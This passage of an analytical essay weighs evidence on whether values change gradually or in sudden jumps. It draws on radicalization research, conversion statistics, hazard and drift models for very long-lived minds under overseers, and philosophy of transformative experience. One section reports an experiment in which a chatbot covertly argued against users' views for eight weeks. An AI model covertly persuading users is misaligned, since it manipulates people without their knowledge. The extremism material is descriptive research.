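A better study would begin with people who are likely to convert soon. If roughly one in ten joined, as at the workshops Barker studied, a team that enrolled a thousand newcomers to a similar group might observe about a hundred conversions. Many of those converts would probably leave during the study, so the team could also see whether their old values came back.

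Participants would answer a few questions about their values every week for two years. Researchers could then average out each person's fluctuations without averaging different people together. With answers from the eight weeks before a suspected change and the eight weeks after it, and a scale as reliable as the benevolence scale, they could detect a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in a single person. This assumes the errors in different weeks are unrelated, which would not hold if someone's mood were low for a month.

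The researchers would then fit two curves to each person's answers, one with a sudden step and one with a steady slope, and see which fit better. They would have to decide beforehand how large a step counts as a jump. To tell jumps from temporary episodes, they would keep questioning everyone for at least ten years, including those who moved away or joined a commune.

New members may give the answers their group expects, so the team would also need reports from friends outside the group and records of how participants spend their time and money. The team could also apply the undoing test by asking converts whether they would stay if one of the group's central claims turned out to be false. Because weekly questions about what matters in life might themselves unsettle people, the team should ask a randomly chosen third of the participants these questions only once a year.

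A study that asks people the same questions every week would be expensive, and it would suit seekers best. Saul was not a seeker and would never have signed up at the door. To find people like him, researchers would have to question many thousands of people who had no thought of converting and wait for some of them to convert.

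## How fast people radicalize, and how deeply

Researchers who study radicalization rarely have questionnaires that people filled in before they radicalized. They have court files, police reports and old social media posts, but most of these record what people did rather than what they cared about.

### Opinions and actions

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) separate the move to extreme opinions from the move to extreme action. They picture each as a pyramid with most people at the bottom. The opinion pyramid rises from people with no interest in a cause, to those who sympathize with its goals, to those who think violence for it is justified, to those who feel personally obliged to act. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism, to political violence and terrorism. Someone can be near the top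 of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

McCauley, writing for ProSocial World, estimates that 99 percent of people with extreme opinions never act on them. He estimates that about 100,000 American Muslims think suicide attacks on civilians in defence of Islam are often or sometimes justified, but that the authorities regard fewer than a thousand as security threats.

There are ordinary reasons for this. Terrorists risk prison or death, and one more attack is unlikely to achieve what the movement wants, so a believer can leave the attacks to others. Most believers also care about their parents, their children or their job, and many know nobody who would help them. The same gap between belief and action exists in peaceful causes. Far more people think factory farming is a moral catastrophe than have ever broken into a farm.

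People can also act without first holding extreme opinions. McCauley notes that many join militant groups for status, comradeship or revenge, or to escape personal problems. The man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016 planned it for up to a year. But he went back to practising Islam only three months before the attack, and showed signs of religious extremism only in the last two weeks.

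Arrests are therefore a poor guide to how often values change. They miss nearly everyone whose opinions became extreme without leading to a crime, and include some people whose values may hardly have changed.

### Crises, lost standing and new friends

A crisis can make people receptive to ideas they would once have ignored, which researchers call a cognitive opening. For example, a man who loses his job and his marriage may start asking why his life went wrong, and a movement may offer an answer. But many extremists have no obvious crisis in their past. Klausen (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*, reconstructed the lives of 135 American jihadist offenders. She found a prolonged personal crisis, such as addiction or unemployment, in 37 cases and a trauma, such as a bereavement, in 26. Together that is at most 63 people, fewer than half. The true number may be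 higher because court files often omit such events, but many people lose a parent or a job without becoming extremists.

Some researchers give more weight to a loss of significance. They argue that people want to matter, and that a person who feels humiliated or passed over may be drawn to a cause that could make him a hero. Researchers at START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, found some support for this in a database of American extremists. Those whose social standing had fallen before their offence were more likely to use violence, whatever their ideology. But everyone in the database was already an extremist, so the comparison can't show that losing status makes people extremists.

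The evidence is better for absorption into a tight group. About half of the extremists in START's database belonged to a close, insular group, and only about a tenth were loners. GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) puts the share of people who radicalized through online propaganda, with no known social contact, at 2 percent. Someone who spends most evenings with people who share a worldview hears few objections to it, and would lose those friends by leaving. Lofland and Stark saw the same thing in the sect they studied.

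Klausen's cases also suggest that people often join a group of extremists before they want to fight. In 63 cases, people first explored new ideas or went through some upheaval, then immersed themselves in such a group, and later talked of wanting to fight. Only 12 people talked of fighting before they joined a group. The records may explain part of this difference, because someone who wants to fight but has nobody to tell may leave no trace of it.

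### Tracing 135 offenders backwards

Klausen, a political scientist, did her study with a grant from the US National Institute of Justice. She identified 331 people who had spent at least part of their youth in the United States, radicalized there, and become jihadist terrorism offenders after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her team researched people from this list in random order until time and money ran out, about halfway through. They excluded 22 people who had too little documentation, which left 135.

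The researchers read court documents, online posts and interviews with relatives, and looked for 24 kinds of behaviour. For each person, they noted the first date on which each behaviour appeared. Where there was evidence to interpret, different readers agreed about 80 percent of the time. Klausen sorted the behaviours into four stages, adapted from a model that two New York police analysts had published in 2007:

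1. *Pre-radicalization.* The person looks for new ideas or new religious authorities, perhaps after a disappointment.
2. *Detachment.* The person visibly changes their way of life, for instance by growing a beard, giving up alcohol or quarrelling with the local mosque.
3. *Peer immersion and training.* The person spends much of their time with other extremists, talks of wanting to act and may practise with weapons.
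4. *Planning and action.* The person prepares an attack, supports someone else's, or tries to join a terrorist group abroad.

In March 2012, Akba Jordan, a young man from North Carolina, was posting on Twitter about women and *Star Wars*. By August 2013 he had grown a beard and was asking on Facebook how hard it was to get into Syria. The next year he pleaded guilty to trying to join a terrorist organization abroad.

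Klausen measured the time from a person's first sign of interest in jihadist ideas until they died in a terrorist act, left to join a group abroad, or were arrested. The table gives her results in months. The last column covers only the time from the first visible change in a person's life to the start of concrete plans, and omits the slowest tenth of cases.

| Group | First sign to arrest, death or departure | Visible change to concrete plans |
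|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 50 | 11.6 |
| Began before 2010 | 64 | 15 |
| Began in 2010 or later | 18.5 | 6.25 |
| Men | 52 | 12 |
| Women | 28 | 4 |
| Raised Muslim | 37 | 8 |
| Converts to Islam | 54 | 16 |

Leaving out the slowest tenth reduces the overall figure from 50 months to 38. Klausen calls both figures medians in some places and averages in others. The fastest quarter typically took one to two years and the slowest quarter more than seven.

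These figures appear to support the gradual view. Most people took years to radicalize, and relatives or friends could usually have noticed a change. Sudden revelations like Saul's were rare. Only 12 of the 135 spoke of a call from God or a sudden realization that they had to fight, although court documents may omit such claims.

But Klausen measured how long people took to commit a crime, and their values may have changed long before that. Two friends from Sudbury, Massachusetts, were watching al-Qaeda videos together by about 2000. Police arrested one of them in 2008, and the two had spent most of the years in between looking for a jihadist group in Pakistan, Yemen or Iraq that would take them. The total time would have been much the same whether their values had changed over a month or over five years.

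The offenders' ages partly support the settling view. In the larger group, the median age at the first sign of extremism was 22, and the numbers dropped off sharply by 33. Yet 51 of the 331 were over 30 when they began. One man arrested in 2013 for planning a suicide attack on an airport in Wichita, Kansas, was 58 and had radicalized recently.

### What can go wrong when researchers work backwards

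Klausen chose people because they had become terrorists, then looked for what had come before. This method can reveal a common sequence, but it can't show how many people begin the sequence and stop. Suppose all 10 people in a city who turned to violence had first sought out a new religious teacher, but so had 1,000 others who stayed peaceful. A researcher who studied only the violent people would find this sign in every case, but anyone who used it to predict violence would be wrong about 99 percent of the people who showed it. Emily Corner, a terrorism researcher quoted in ANU's *Can science predict who's at risk of radicalising to violent extremism?*, makes a similar complaint about current risk assessment tools, which rely on known cases.

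Hindsight can also make a change seem to have taken longer than it did. A researcher who knows that a man became a terrorist may treat an angry remark from six years earlier as the start of the process, even though thousands of people make such remarks and never become terrorists. Missing evidence can have the opposite effect. Klausen found women's early steps hard to date, perhaps because they took most of them online. If their first months of interest left no trace, women would seem to radicalize faster than they did.

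Offenders' own accounts don't settle how fast they radicalized. Douglas McCain, who died fighting for the Islamic State in 2014, tweeted that year that he had come to Islam ten years before. But he kept breaking its rules for years, and Klausen judged that he became serious only in 2010. She thinks he backdated his conversion, a biographical reconstruction that made the change look longer rather than more sudden.

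### Did radicalization speed up after 2010?

Some of the fall from 64 months to 18.5 comes from when Klausen stopped counting. She published in 2016, so her data can include a man who took an interest in jihadism in 2003 and acted nine years later, but not one who took an interest in 2012 and waited just as long. The later group therefore has no very slow cases.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The calculation assumes that nothing sped up, so people in both periods take 64 months on average to act. It also assumes that their chance of acting is the same every month and that new people start at a steady rate from the beginning of 2010 to the end of 2015. Those who had acted by the end of 2015 would then have taken only about 20 months on average, which is close to Klausen's figure.

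This probably isn't the whole explanation. On the same assumptions, about seven of the 80 people who began before 2010 should have taken six months or less. Klausen found only four people that fast in the entire study, all from 2014 or 2015. Her own explanations are also plausible. Social media made recruiters easier to find, and the Islamic State accepted almost anyone. Police had also begun to stop travellers at the airport, which would shorten the measured time even if people's opinions changed no faster.

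Other American figures show a smaller change. START (2018) reports that among US foreign fighters, the average time between first exposure to extremist beliefs and first extremist act fell from about 18 months in 2005 to 13 months in 2016. A fair test would take people who began in different years, follow them all for the same length of time, and include those who never acted.

Of the four fast cases, Jaelyn Young's comes closest to an abrupt change. She was a student in Mississippi and former cheerleader who converted to Islam in April 2015. By May, her posts about the Islamic State had caught the FBI's attention. Agents later arrested her and her fiancé as they tried to fly to Turkey on their way to join it. A friend, cousin or partner was involved in all four cases, so even the fastest changes were partly social. It is harder to know whether the changes lasted, because someone in prison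 has little chance to show what she would now choose freely.

### Can it happen in days?

Australian officials describe changes much faster than any of these. In August 2024 Mike Burgess, head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, raised the country's terrorism threat level and said people were radicalizing more quickly. The same week, The Nightly quoted him as saying people online could "get there in a matter of days, not months or years". Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, repeated that radicalization could now take days and weeks.

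Federal police commissioner Krissy Barrett made a similar claim, though only about some cases, in *AFP Commissioner Statement on Funding of Counter-Terrorism Online Centre* (2026). In October her colleague Sandra Booth told a parliamentary inquiry that artificial intelligence was one of the causes, according to Xinhua's *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026).

These officials have seen evidence that researchers haven't, so their claims deserve to be taken seriously. But they seem to be describing the speed of different things. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, Burgess (2024) described acceleration as people moving to violence with little warning and little planning. That is the speed of the final step, which a person could take on impulse after years of holding the same opinions. Booth spoke of how quickly people could be radicalized or manipulated, but a recruiter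 who blackmails or flatters a teenager into a crime may not have changed the teenager's values.

Radicalization may also look faster than it is because the authorities notice it late. Burgess said in 2025 that almost all the people in the previous year's possible terrorism cases had been unknown to ASIO and the police. If officers first hear of a boy on Monday and he tries to attack someone on Friday, they have seen five days of a process that may have taken two years. The Nice attacker showed visible extremism for two weeks, but his plan was much older.

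It is also unclear how deep these changes go. Burgess says that in many of ASIO's cases, the minors had no coherent ideology beyond an attraction to violence. One suspect had apparently drawn on both Islamic State and neo-Nazi propaganda. Someone who takes up two movements so hostile to each other may have already wanted to hurt people and only adopted new slogans, or may want company more than either cause.

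For VOX-Pol's *Extremists are targeting young Australians who crave belonging. What can we do?*, researchers interviewed six case managers about 17 radicalized young clients and found something similar. Much of the radicalization had come through personal relationships rather than internet forums, and the clients had clear unmet needs. *Community, more than conviction* likewise argues that extremist communities attract young people by meeting such needs. If belonging keeps them there, they may have joined quickly without yet acquiring new values.

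Vision of Humanity's *Youth Terror Warning* (2026) reports that in November a judge in New South Wales sentenced a 16-year-old who, at 14, had planned a terrorist attack in Sydney. Minors make up 40 percent of Australia's active counterterrorism cases, and according to the article, the risk lies at home and at school as much as online.

Published research supports the claim that some people radicalize faster than they used to, but not that their values change in days. Klausen's fastest offenders took four to six months. NDTV reports that the Global Terrorism Index 2026 describes recruitment times falling from months to weeks, which is still slower than the officials' most striking cases. These figures can't rule out a change within days, since Klausen's data end a decade ago and mostly concern adults. Police could help settle the question by publishing, without names, the dates when people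 first looked at extremist material, which seized phones and computers would often show.

### What happens when a chatbot does the persuading

In experiments with chatbots, researchers know when the persuasion began, so they don't start timing it too late. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

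The experiment measured opinion about an economic policy rather than values, and such an opinion can change simply because someone learns new facts or comes to believe different ones. We therefore can't conclude from the 21-point result that a chatbot can convert anyone in an afternoon, or from the 1-point result that people's values are safe from slow, hidden influence. The covert chatbot could also make its arguments only when the subject came up, so its users may have heard far fewer of them than one would expect over eight weeks.

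Even on policy, part of the effect of open persuasion wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in an experiment on British political issues that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to a chatbot remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, eight or nine would be left, a lasting effect for one conversation, though most of the shift would have been temporary.

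Chatbots can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and behaviour separately and found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour. But extremist groups offer friends, enemies and a role in life as well as arguments, so an experiment with a chatbot that only argues can't show how fast someone would change when offered all of these.

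### Leaving without changing one's mind

People often disengage from terrorism, at least as measured by reoffending. In one study of about 400 people convicted of terrorism offences, only 10, or 2.5 percent, committed another. In all, 18.7 percent committed a new crime of some kind, mostly ordinary offences such as traffic violations. The risk of reoffending was highest in the first five years after conviction and then fell sharply.

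Attacks by fighters who come home from wars abroad also tend to happen soon after they return. In data on 230 jihadists who had returned to Western countries, most attempted attacks came within a year, and the median delay was four months.

Most people with extreme opinions never commit terrorism, so very few former prisoners would reoffend even if they kept all their opinions and were merely as inactive as other people who share them. Prison, police surveillance, the collapse of a group or growing older could each stop someone from acting without changing what they think is right. A low reoffending rate therefore does not show that most of these people went back to their old values, which is what the settling view would predict.

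Elton Simpson's case shows how misleading a quiet period can be. The FBI arrested him in 2010 over a plan to join a Somali jihadist group, and a court put him on probation for lying to FBI agents. For the next five years he did little to alarm the police, though he lived among people who shared his views. In 2015 he and his flatmate opened fire at an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas.

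Simpson may be unusual. Klausen found that people who took practical steps towards terrorism generally kept trying until they were dead, under arrest or abroad. But she would have found this even if most people give up, because those who gave up quietly would never have appeared on her list.

Some people seem to change their views as well. Burgess described several teenagers who had advocated mass killing and later rejected both violence and extremism, especially when their parents were actively involved. His agency presumably had to judge this from what the teenagers said and did, and a teenager under investigation has good reason to claim to have changed.

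McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that authorities might be better at stopping extremist action if they gave up trying to change extremist opinions. That may be sensible policy, whether or not the state has any right to change opinions by pressure. But it would leave less evidence about what former extremists believe, which is already much scarcer than evidence about whether they reoffend. Barker's figures on people who left the Unification Church also don't show what those people believed afterward. To find out, researchers would have to interview former members years later, when they no longer had anything to gain by claiming to have changed.

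## How the risk would add up over a very long life

A yearly risk too small to worry someone with eighty years to live could matter a great deal to a mind with a thousand years. How much it matters depends on whether the risk stays the same, differs between people or fades with age, and on whether people who change their values change back later. The models below use illustrative rates, followed by rough estimates from real conversion counts.

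### If the risk never changes

Suppose a mind has a 0.4 percent chance of a jump in any year. Its chance of getting through one year without a jump is 0.996, through two years 0.996 × 0.996, and through a hundred years 0.996^100, or about 0.67. So the chance of at least one jump in a century is about 33 percent.

Since a jump can come at any moment in the year, mathematicians usually write this with the exponential function:

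chance of at least one jump by year t = 1 − exp(−ht)

Here h is the hazard rate, 0.004 a year, and exp(−ht) is the chance of no jump over t years. The formula puts the chance of at least one jump at 27 percent after eighty years, 33 percent after a century and 98 percent after a millennium. If a jump doesn't change the likelihood of another, the average number of jumps is ht, which is four in a thousand years.

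The cumulative risk depends only on the annual rate multiplied by the number of years. If the true rate were 0.04 percent a year, the chance over a thousand years would be 33 percent, the same as over a century at 0.4 percent. A forecaster therefore needs to know the rate at least to within a factor of ten or so.

The formula holds for a real mind only if the mind's past has no effect on its risk. A mind that had kept its values for nine hundred years would be exactly as likely to lose them next year as a new one. That might be roughly true if its surroundings kept supplying new friends, losses and ideas at a steady pace, and if it never became more rigid or better at resisting their influence. But in the cusp model, people near the tipping point are at far greater risk than people far from it, so a constant rate could at best be an average over quiet and dangerous periods.

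### If some minds are more susceptible than others

A risk can appear to fall because the most susceptible people have already changed, as may happen with religious switching. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* uses an imaginary medical trial in which half of the untreated patients have a death rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the other half have a rate of 0.1, so the average starts at 0.3. After five units of time, most of the high-risk patients have died, and the average among the survivors is about 0.15, although no individual's risk has changed.

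Real people presumably differ by degrees rather than falling into two groups. Statisticians often give each person a multiplier, so that someone with a multiplier of 2 has twice the average risk. They commonly assume that the multipliers follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves that never goes below zero and can have a long tail of high values. If the multipliers average 1 and have a variance of v, then

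chance of at least one jump by year t = 1 − (1 + vht)^(−1/v)

With the same average rate of 0.4 percent and a variance of 4, the chance is 21 percent in a century and 51 percent in a millennium. A variance of 4 means that people's susceptibility differs very widely. The median person would have a risk of about 0.07 percent a year, while the most susceptible tenth would carry nearly 60 percent of the total risk.

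The gamma distribution is popular partly because it makes the algebra easy. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* cites a better reason, a proof by Abbring and van den Berg. In many models of this type, the multipliers among those who have not yet had the event approach a gamma distribution over time, even if they started with a different one. But the proof does not give the variance for changes in values.

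The 51 percent figure is a forecast for a randomly chosen mind, but each mind has its own level of risk, which stays constant over time. If a company happened to copy someone with three times the average risk and ran a thousand copies of her for a thousand years, it should expect nearly all of them to jump.

A person's record gives some guidance about whom to copy. In this model, the best estimate of the yearly risk for someone who has had m jumps in t years is

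(0.25 + m) / (62.5 + t)

For a sixty-year-old who has never had a jump, this comes to 0.2 percent, and for one who has had a single jump it is about 1 percent. But having had no jumps by sixty lowers the long-run risk only modestly. That person would still have a 43 percent chance of at least one jump in the next thousand years, compared with 51 percent for someone about whom nothing is known.

Some people may be entirely immune. Statisticians call a model that allows for this a cure model, because it is mainly used in studies where some patients will never relapse. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* combines a cure model with gamma-distributed differences in risk. In a simpler version, suppose that 60 percent of people can never have a jump and the rest have a risk of 1 percent a year. The average risk is again 0.4 percent a year at the start. The chance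 that a randomly chosen mind will have a jump is 25 percent over a century and 40 percent over a millennium, and it never rises above 40 percent.

Similar arithmetic applies when everyone has the same risk but nobody knows what it is. In a 1998 paper on why people discount future rewards, Sozou treated the hazard rate as uncertain and gave it an exponential distribution (explained in Said 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*). An exponential distribution is a gamma distribution with a relative variance of 1. If the average is still 0.4 percent, the chance of a jump within a thousand years is 80 percent.

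If people differ in their susceptibility to abrupt value change, an overseer who relies on a hundred people can expect some of them to keep their values. If everyone shares the same unknown rate of change and it turns out to be high, nearly all of them will change, and hiring a more varied group would not help.

### If the risk fades with age

On the settling view, a mind's own risk falls as it gets older. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and then decays exponentially, dropping to about 37 percent of its previous level every twenty years:

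h(t) = 0.01 × exp(−t/20)

The yearly risks add up to a total that approaches 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and never exceeds it, so the chance of ever having a jump is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 percent. Nearly all of this risk comes in the first century, and the next nine hundred years add about a tenth of a percentage point.

This result depends on the risk falling all the way to zero. Suppose instead that it never drops below 0.05 percent a year, because even a very settled mind occasionally loses everyone it knows or meets an idea it has no answer to. That minimum would raise the chance over eighty years only from 18 to 21 percent, but it would raise the chance over a thousand years from 18 to 50 percent.

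The speed of the decline matters too. If the risk halved every time the mind's age doubled, the total would still grow without limit, though very slowly. To keep the total down, the risk has to fall considerably faster than that.

### If people come back

Those who rely on a mind may care less about whether it has ever had a jump than about whether it has its old values now. Suppose minds leave their original values at 0.4 percent a year, and those that have left return at 2 percent a year. After a century or two the numbers leaving and returning balance, and the share of minds away at any time is

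h / (h + r) = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.02)

where r is the return rate. This comes to about 17 percent. Over a thousand years, 98 percent of minds would leave at least once, and an average mind would leave about three times and spend some 160 years away. Fifty years, the average length of one absence, is a short episode in such a life but long enough to ruin a government that depended on that mind.

The problem would nearly disappear if minds returned to their earlier values faster. Most of the people who joined the Unification Church in Barker's study left within two years, which implies a leaving rate of at least 35 percent a year. If minds returned to their earlier values at that rate, only about 1 percent would be away from them at any time. But people who leave a movement don't necessarily go back to what they valued before, as Gudrun and Werner's lives show.

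If a mind's original values have no extra pull, returning to them is like any other conversion. Suppose ten worldviews are equally attractive, and each conversion moves a mind at random to one of the other nine. At a conversion rate of 0.4 percent a year, about 89 percent of minds would hold something other than their original worldview after a thousand years. Real minds might fall anywhere between these cases, and might also differ in how readily they convert. *Modeling unobserved heterogeneity in multistate event history data* gives the mathematics for adding such hidden differences to models in which people move between several states.

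### Why a model of drift can miss jumps

A common way to model drift with a set point is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, originally a description of a particle in a fluid. In a simple yearly version, a value x moves part of the way back towards its set point m each year and also receives a small random push e:

xₜ₊₁ = m + 0.8(xₜ − m) + eₜ

If the pushes have a variance of 0.36, the value fluctuates around the set point with a variance of 1. It spends about two-thirds of its time within one unit of the set point, whether ten years have passed or a thousand.

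Now let the set point itself jump by 3 units, up or down with equal chance, at a rate of 0.4 percent a year. There will be 0.004t jumps on average in t years. Since their directions are independent, each jump adds the square of its size to the variance:

added variance = 0.004 × 9 × t

That adds 0.36 to the variance after ten years and 36 after a thousand. A forecaster who saw a total variance of 1.36 after ten years might conclude that values wander slightly more widely than they really do, and would still expect about 1.36 after a thousand years. The true variance would be 37, and a typical mind would be about six units from where it started instead of about one.

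*Estimation of multiple change points under a generalised Ornstein-Uhlenbeck framework* (2016) describes the constant set point as a notable weakness of the standard model for many financial data sets, and develops a way to find the dates when the set point shifts. For preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention both political scientists' models of gradual change and "regime-switching" models, in which the parameters behind a person's choices change abruptly.

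A forecaster could drop the set point and model values as a random walk, in which small changes accumulate. If fitted to all the data, including the jumps, this model would get the thousand-year spread about right. But it would treat every mind as changing a little at a time, which would leave an overseer who relied on it badly unprepared for the next decade. It would put the chance of a mind's underlying values moving by 2.5 units or more over ten years at about 0.003 percent, when the real chance is nearly 4 percent.

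The jumps would also be hard to see in a survey. In a ten-year panel of 1,000 people, about 40 would have one. If 20 went up and 20 went down, the panel's average would not move, and a typical imbalance would shift it by only about 0.02 units. A large change in one person's score would not reliably indicate a jump either. If researchers measured everyone once at the start and once at the end, about 44 people would seem to have moved by 3 units or more, including 24 whose set point had never changed.

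German personality data look somewhat like this. *The base-rate and longer-term relevance of year-to-year change in personality traits* (2024) followed 7,005 people for up to six years. About a fifth of the year-to-year changes were at least one standard deviation, but rises and falls were equally common, so they cancelled out in the average. Much of the change faded in later years, though some lasted, especially after large falls. If scores in successive years correlated at 0.7, ordinary fluctuation and measurement error would be enough to produce that many large changes. The study also measured traits rather than values.

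Psychologists don't yet have records long enough to show how rare, large changes add up, but evolutionary biologists do. Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, found that species fluctuated within bounds over shorter periods but diverged increasingly over periods of 1 to 360 million years. The best-fitting model combined bounded fluctuation with rare, large bursts of change. Someone with only the shorter records would have seen what looked very much like a set point.

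In *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* (2026), Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade used the body sizes of 21,374 vertebrate species to compare a plain random walk with a model that also allowed sudden shifts in the size to which a species was adapting. These shifts occurred in only about 6 percent of the branches of the evolutionary tree but accounted for up to 75 percent of the divergence that appeared gradual under the plain random walk. The comparison shows how much sudden change can be counted as gradual in a drift model without making the fit obviously bad, though body size in animals is no evidence about values in people.

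### Rates from real conversion counts

The yearly conversion rate is the number of conversions divided by the person-years at risk, which is the total time people were observed and could still have converted. Hui and colleagues observed 46 conversions among 455 non-Christians in three years. The 409 who did not convert contribute three years each. If the conversions were spread evenly, the 46 converts contribute about a year and a half each. That makes 1,296 person-years and a rate of about 3.5 percent a year. With only 46 conversions, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.7 percent.

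The Dutch panel gives only minimum yearly rates for joining and leaving Christianity. Bleidorn and colleagues counted 181 people who became Christians and 450 who left Christianity, among about 20,000 adults over eleven yearly waves. If everyone had stayed for the ten years between the first and last waves, the panel would cover 200,000 person-years, and the yearly rates would be 0.09 percent for converting and 0.23 percent for leaving. The true rates must be higher, because many people were in the panel for less time and each rate should count only those who could make that change, non-Christians for converting and Christians for leaving.

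American rates of religious switching depend heavily on age. A report from BYU, a university run by the Latter-day Saints, cites a study in which 16 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had no religion, rising to 27 percent when they were 18 to 23. If this took about five and a half years and nobody moved the other way, around 2.5 percent of the religious ones left each year. Pew Research Center's *Religious switching* (2025) found that 35 percent of adults had switched at some age. If the average adult is fifty and the average switcher changed at twenty, that is roughly 0.9 percent a year. After the age of thirty, the rate estimated earlier from Pew's figures was only about 0.15 percent a year.

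People can change affiliation without changing their values. Purely for illustration, the last column of the table is calculated as if one in ten changes of affiliation were a real jump in values and the rate stayed constant.

| Change counted | Yearly rate | Chance of a jump in 1,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Young Chinese adults becoming Protestant | 3.5% | 97% |
| American teenagers leaving religion | 2.5% | 92% |
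| Americans switching at any age | 0.9% | 59% |
| Dutch adults leaving Christianity | at least 0.23% | at least 20% |
| Americans switching after thirty | 0.15% | 14% |
| Dutch adults becoming Christian | at least 0.09% | at least 9% |

The highest rate is about forty times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from differences in who was sampled. Hui and colleagues recruited partly through churches, so some of their volunteers may already have been on the way to converting, whereas the Dutch sample was meant to represent the whole country. If most changes of affiliation were jumps, the illustrative rate of 0.4 percent would fit some of these rows but still be too high for others. These figures cover only religion, so political conversions and changes after parenthood or bereavement would add to the total.

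### Why eighty-year lives can't settle it

Very different models can give the same risk over a human lifetime. The next table uses starting rates chosen so that about 27 percent of people have a jump within eighty years in every model.

| Model | By year 20 | By year 80 | By year 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant risk | 8% | 27% | 98% |
| Risk varies between people (variance 4) | 12% | 27% | 58% |
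| Risk fades over 20 years | 19% | 27% | 28% |

Good human data could still rule out some of these models, because they differ in when the jumps happen. Religious switching is concentrated before age thirty, which counts against a constant risk shared by everyone. But the thousand-year total depends mainly on the risk that remains after the early decline, which is small and hard to measure. In the model where the risk starts at 1 percent a year and fades, about 5 of 1,000 people followed from the beginning would have a first jump between years sixty and eighty if the risk fell to zero, and about 13 would if it never fell below 0.05 percent a year. Wrongly classifying a handful of people as having changed would hide the difference.

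Even a perfect measurement of the risk at age eighty would not show the risk at two hundred. It might keep falling, level off, or rise again as people outlived their companions. If susceptibility varies between people, the long-run risk also depends on those least susceptible, and eighty years is too short to distinguish someone whose values would change abruptly once in two thousand years from someone whose values never would.

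Gradual drift raises the same problem. Replication Index's *Personality over time a historic review* (2021) estimated from early studies that personality scores one year apart correlate at 0.96. If stability decays at a constant rate, the correlation would be about 0.65 after ten years and almost zero after a hundred, though the review warns that the rate may not be constant. If a set point instead kept the correlation from falling below 0.4, the same one-year figure would give 0.70 after ten years and 0.40 after a hundred. The two ten-year figures would be hard to distinguish in small studies.

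It is also hard to know why a risk falls. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, explain that if each person can have an event only once, hidden differences in susceptibility can look exactly like a real change in risk over time. Repeated events help separate the two, since more susceptible people will keep having them. But in simulations with only a few events per person, standard tests often found hidden differences that did not exist. This error became rarer as the number of events per person rose towards ten, but very few people convert that many times.

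Repeated events don't rule out the possibility that each person's own history changes their risk. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, illustrate this with an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes that colour more likely on the next, so some urns end up mostly red and others mostly black. Suppose instead that each urn has a fixed share of red balls from the start, with every share equally likely. Every possible sequence of draws has exactly the same probability under both procedures, so no statistical test of the draws can distinguish the two.

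Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that every model based on fixed differences has an equivalent of this kind, including the settled dispositions model from the panel studies. In that equivalent, people have no fixed disposition. Each new answer depends on the average of all their earlier answers, and new experiences count for less over time. So the survey evidence that adults have settled values fits equally well with adults who are still updating their values based on an ever longer past.

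A mind that has kept its values for nine hundred years may have been resistant to change from the start, or each quiet year may have made it a little more resistant. Both explanations predict the same future if the mind is left alone, but different futures if an overseer restores it from a copy archived nine hundred years earlier. The restored copy would be as safe as the mind it replaces if the resistance was there from the start, but if the resistance built up over the years, the copy would lack it and face the same risk as a new mind.

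## Whether approving of one's new values justifies the change

A convert and a copy restored from before the conversion would each approve of their own values, so an overseer can't decide between them by asking whether the convert approves of the new ones. Philosophers have mostly considered the problem from before the change, asking whether people can rationally choose something that will alter the values they use to make choices.

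### The missing number

L. A. Paul argues that people cannot choose rationally in the ordinary way when they face a transformative experience. Such an experience both teaches them what something is like (epistemic transformation) and changes their core preferences (personal transformation). A first taste of durian fruit usually does only the former.

The philosopher Daniel Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, breaks her argument into steps. It starts from the standard procedure for a rational choice:

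1. Take one option, list its possible outcomes and give each a value.
2. Estimate how probable each outcome is.
3. Multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. The total is the option's expected utility.
4. Do the same for the other options and choose the one with the highest total.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to enter a convent. She thinks she has a 70 percent chance of finding faith there and a 30 percent chance of leaving disappointed. If disappointment is worth −10 to her and staying at home is worth 0, her choice depends on the value of finding faith. She should enter if that value is 5, which gives the convent an expected utility of 0.5, but stay at home if it is 4, which gives −0.2.

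Paul argues that the woman can't supply this number. Much of the value of a life lies in what it is like to live it, and people normally judge that by imagining themselves living it. She can't imagine what it is like to hold a faith she has never held, and better estimates of the probabilities wouldn't help.

Personal transformation would remain a problem even if a woman considering becoming a nun could see her future. She might see herself getting up at five to pray and loving it, but she would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her present preferences, which make it look dreary, or by the preferences she would have as a nun.

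Some critics reject the procedure itself. Many economists treat preferences as patterns in what people choose, so a choice is rational if the pattern is consistent. Others hold that a rational person acts on her current preferences, however uncertain she is. Both approaches avoid Paul's problem, but neither settles whether the woman's later contentment should count.

### Testimony, similar experiences and imagination

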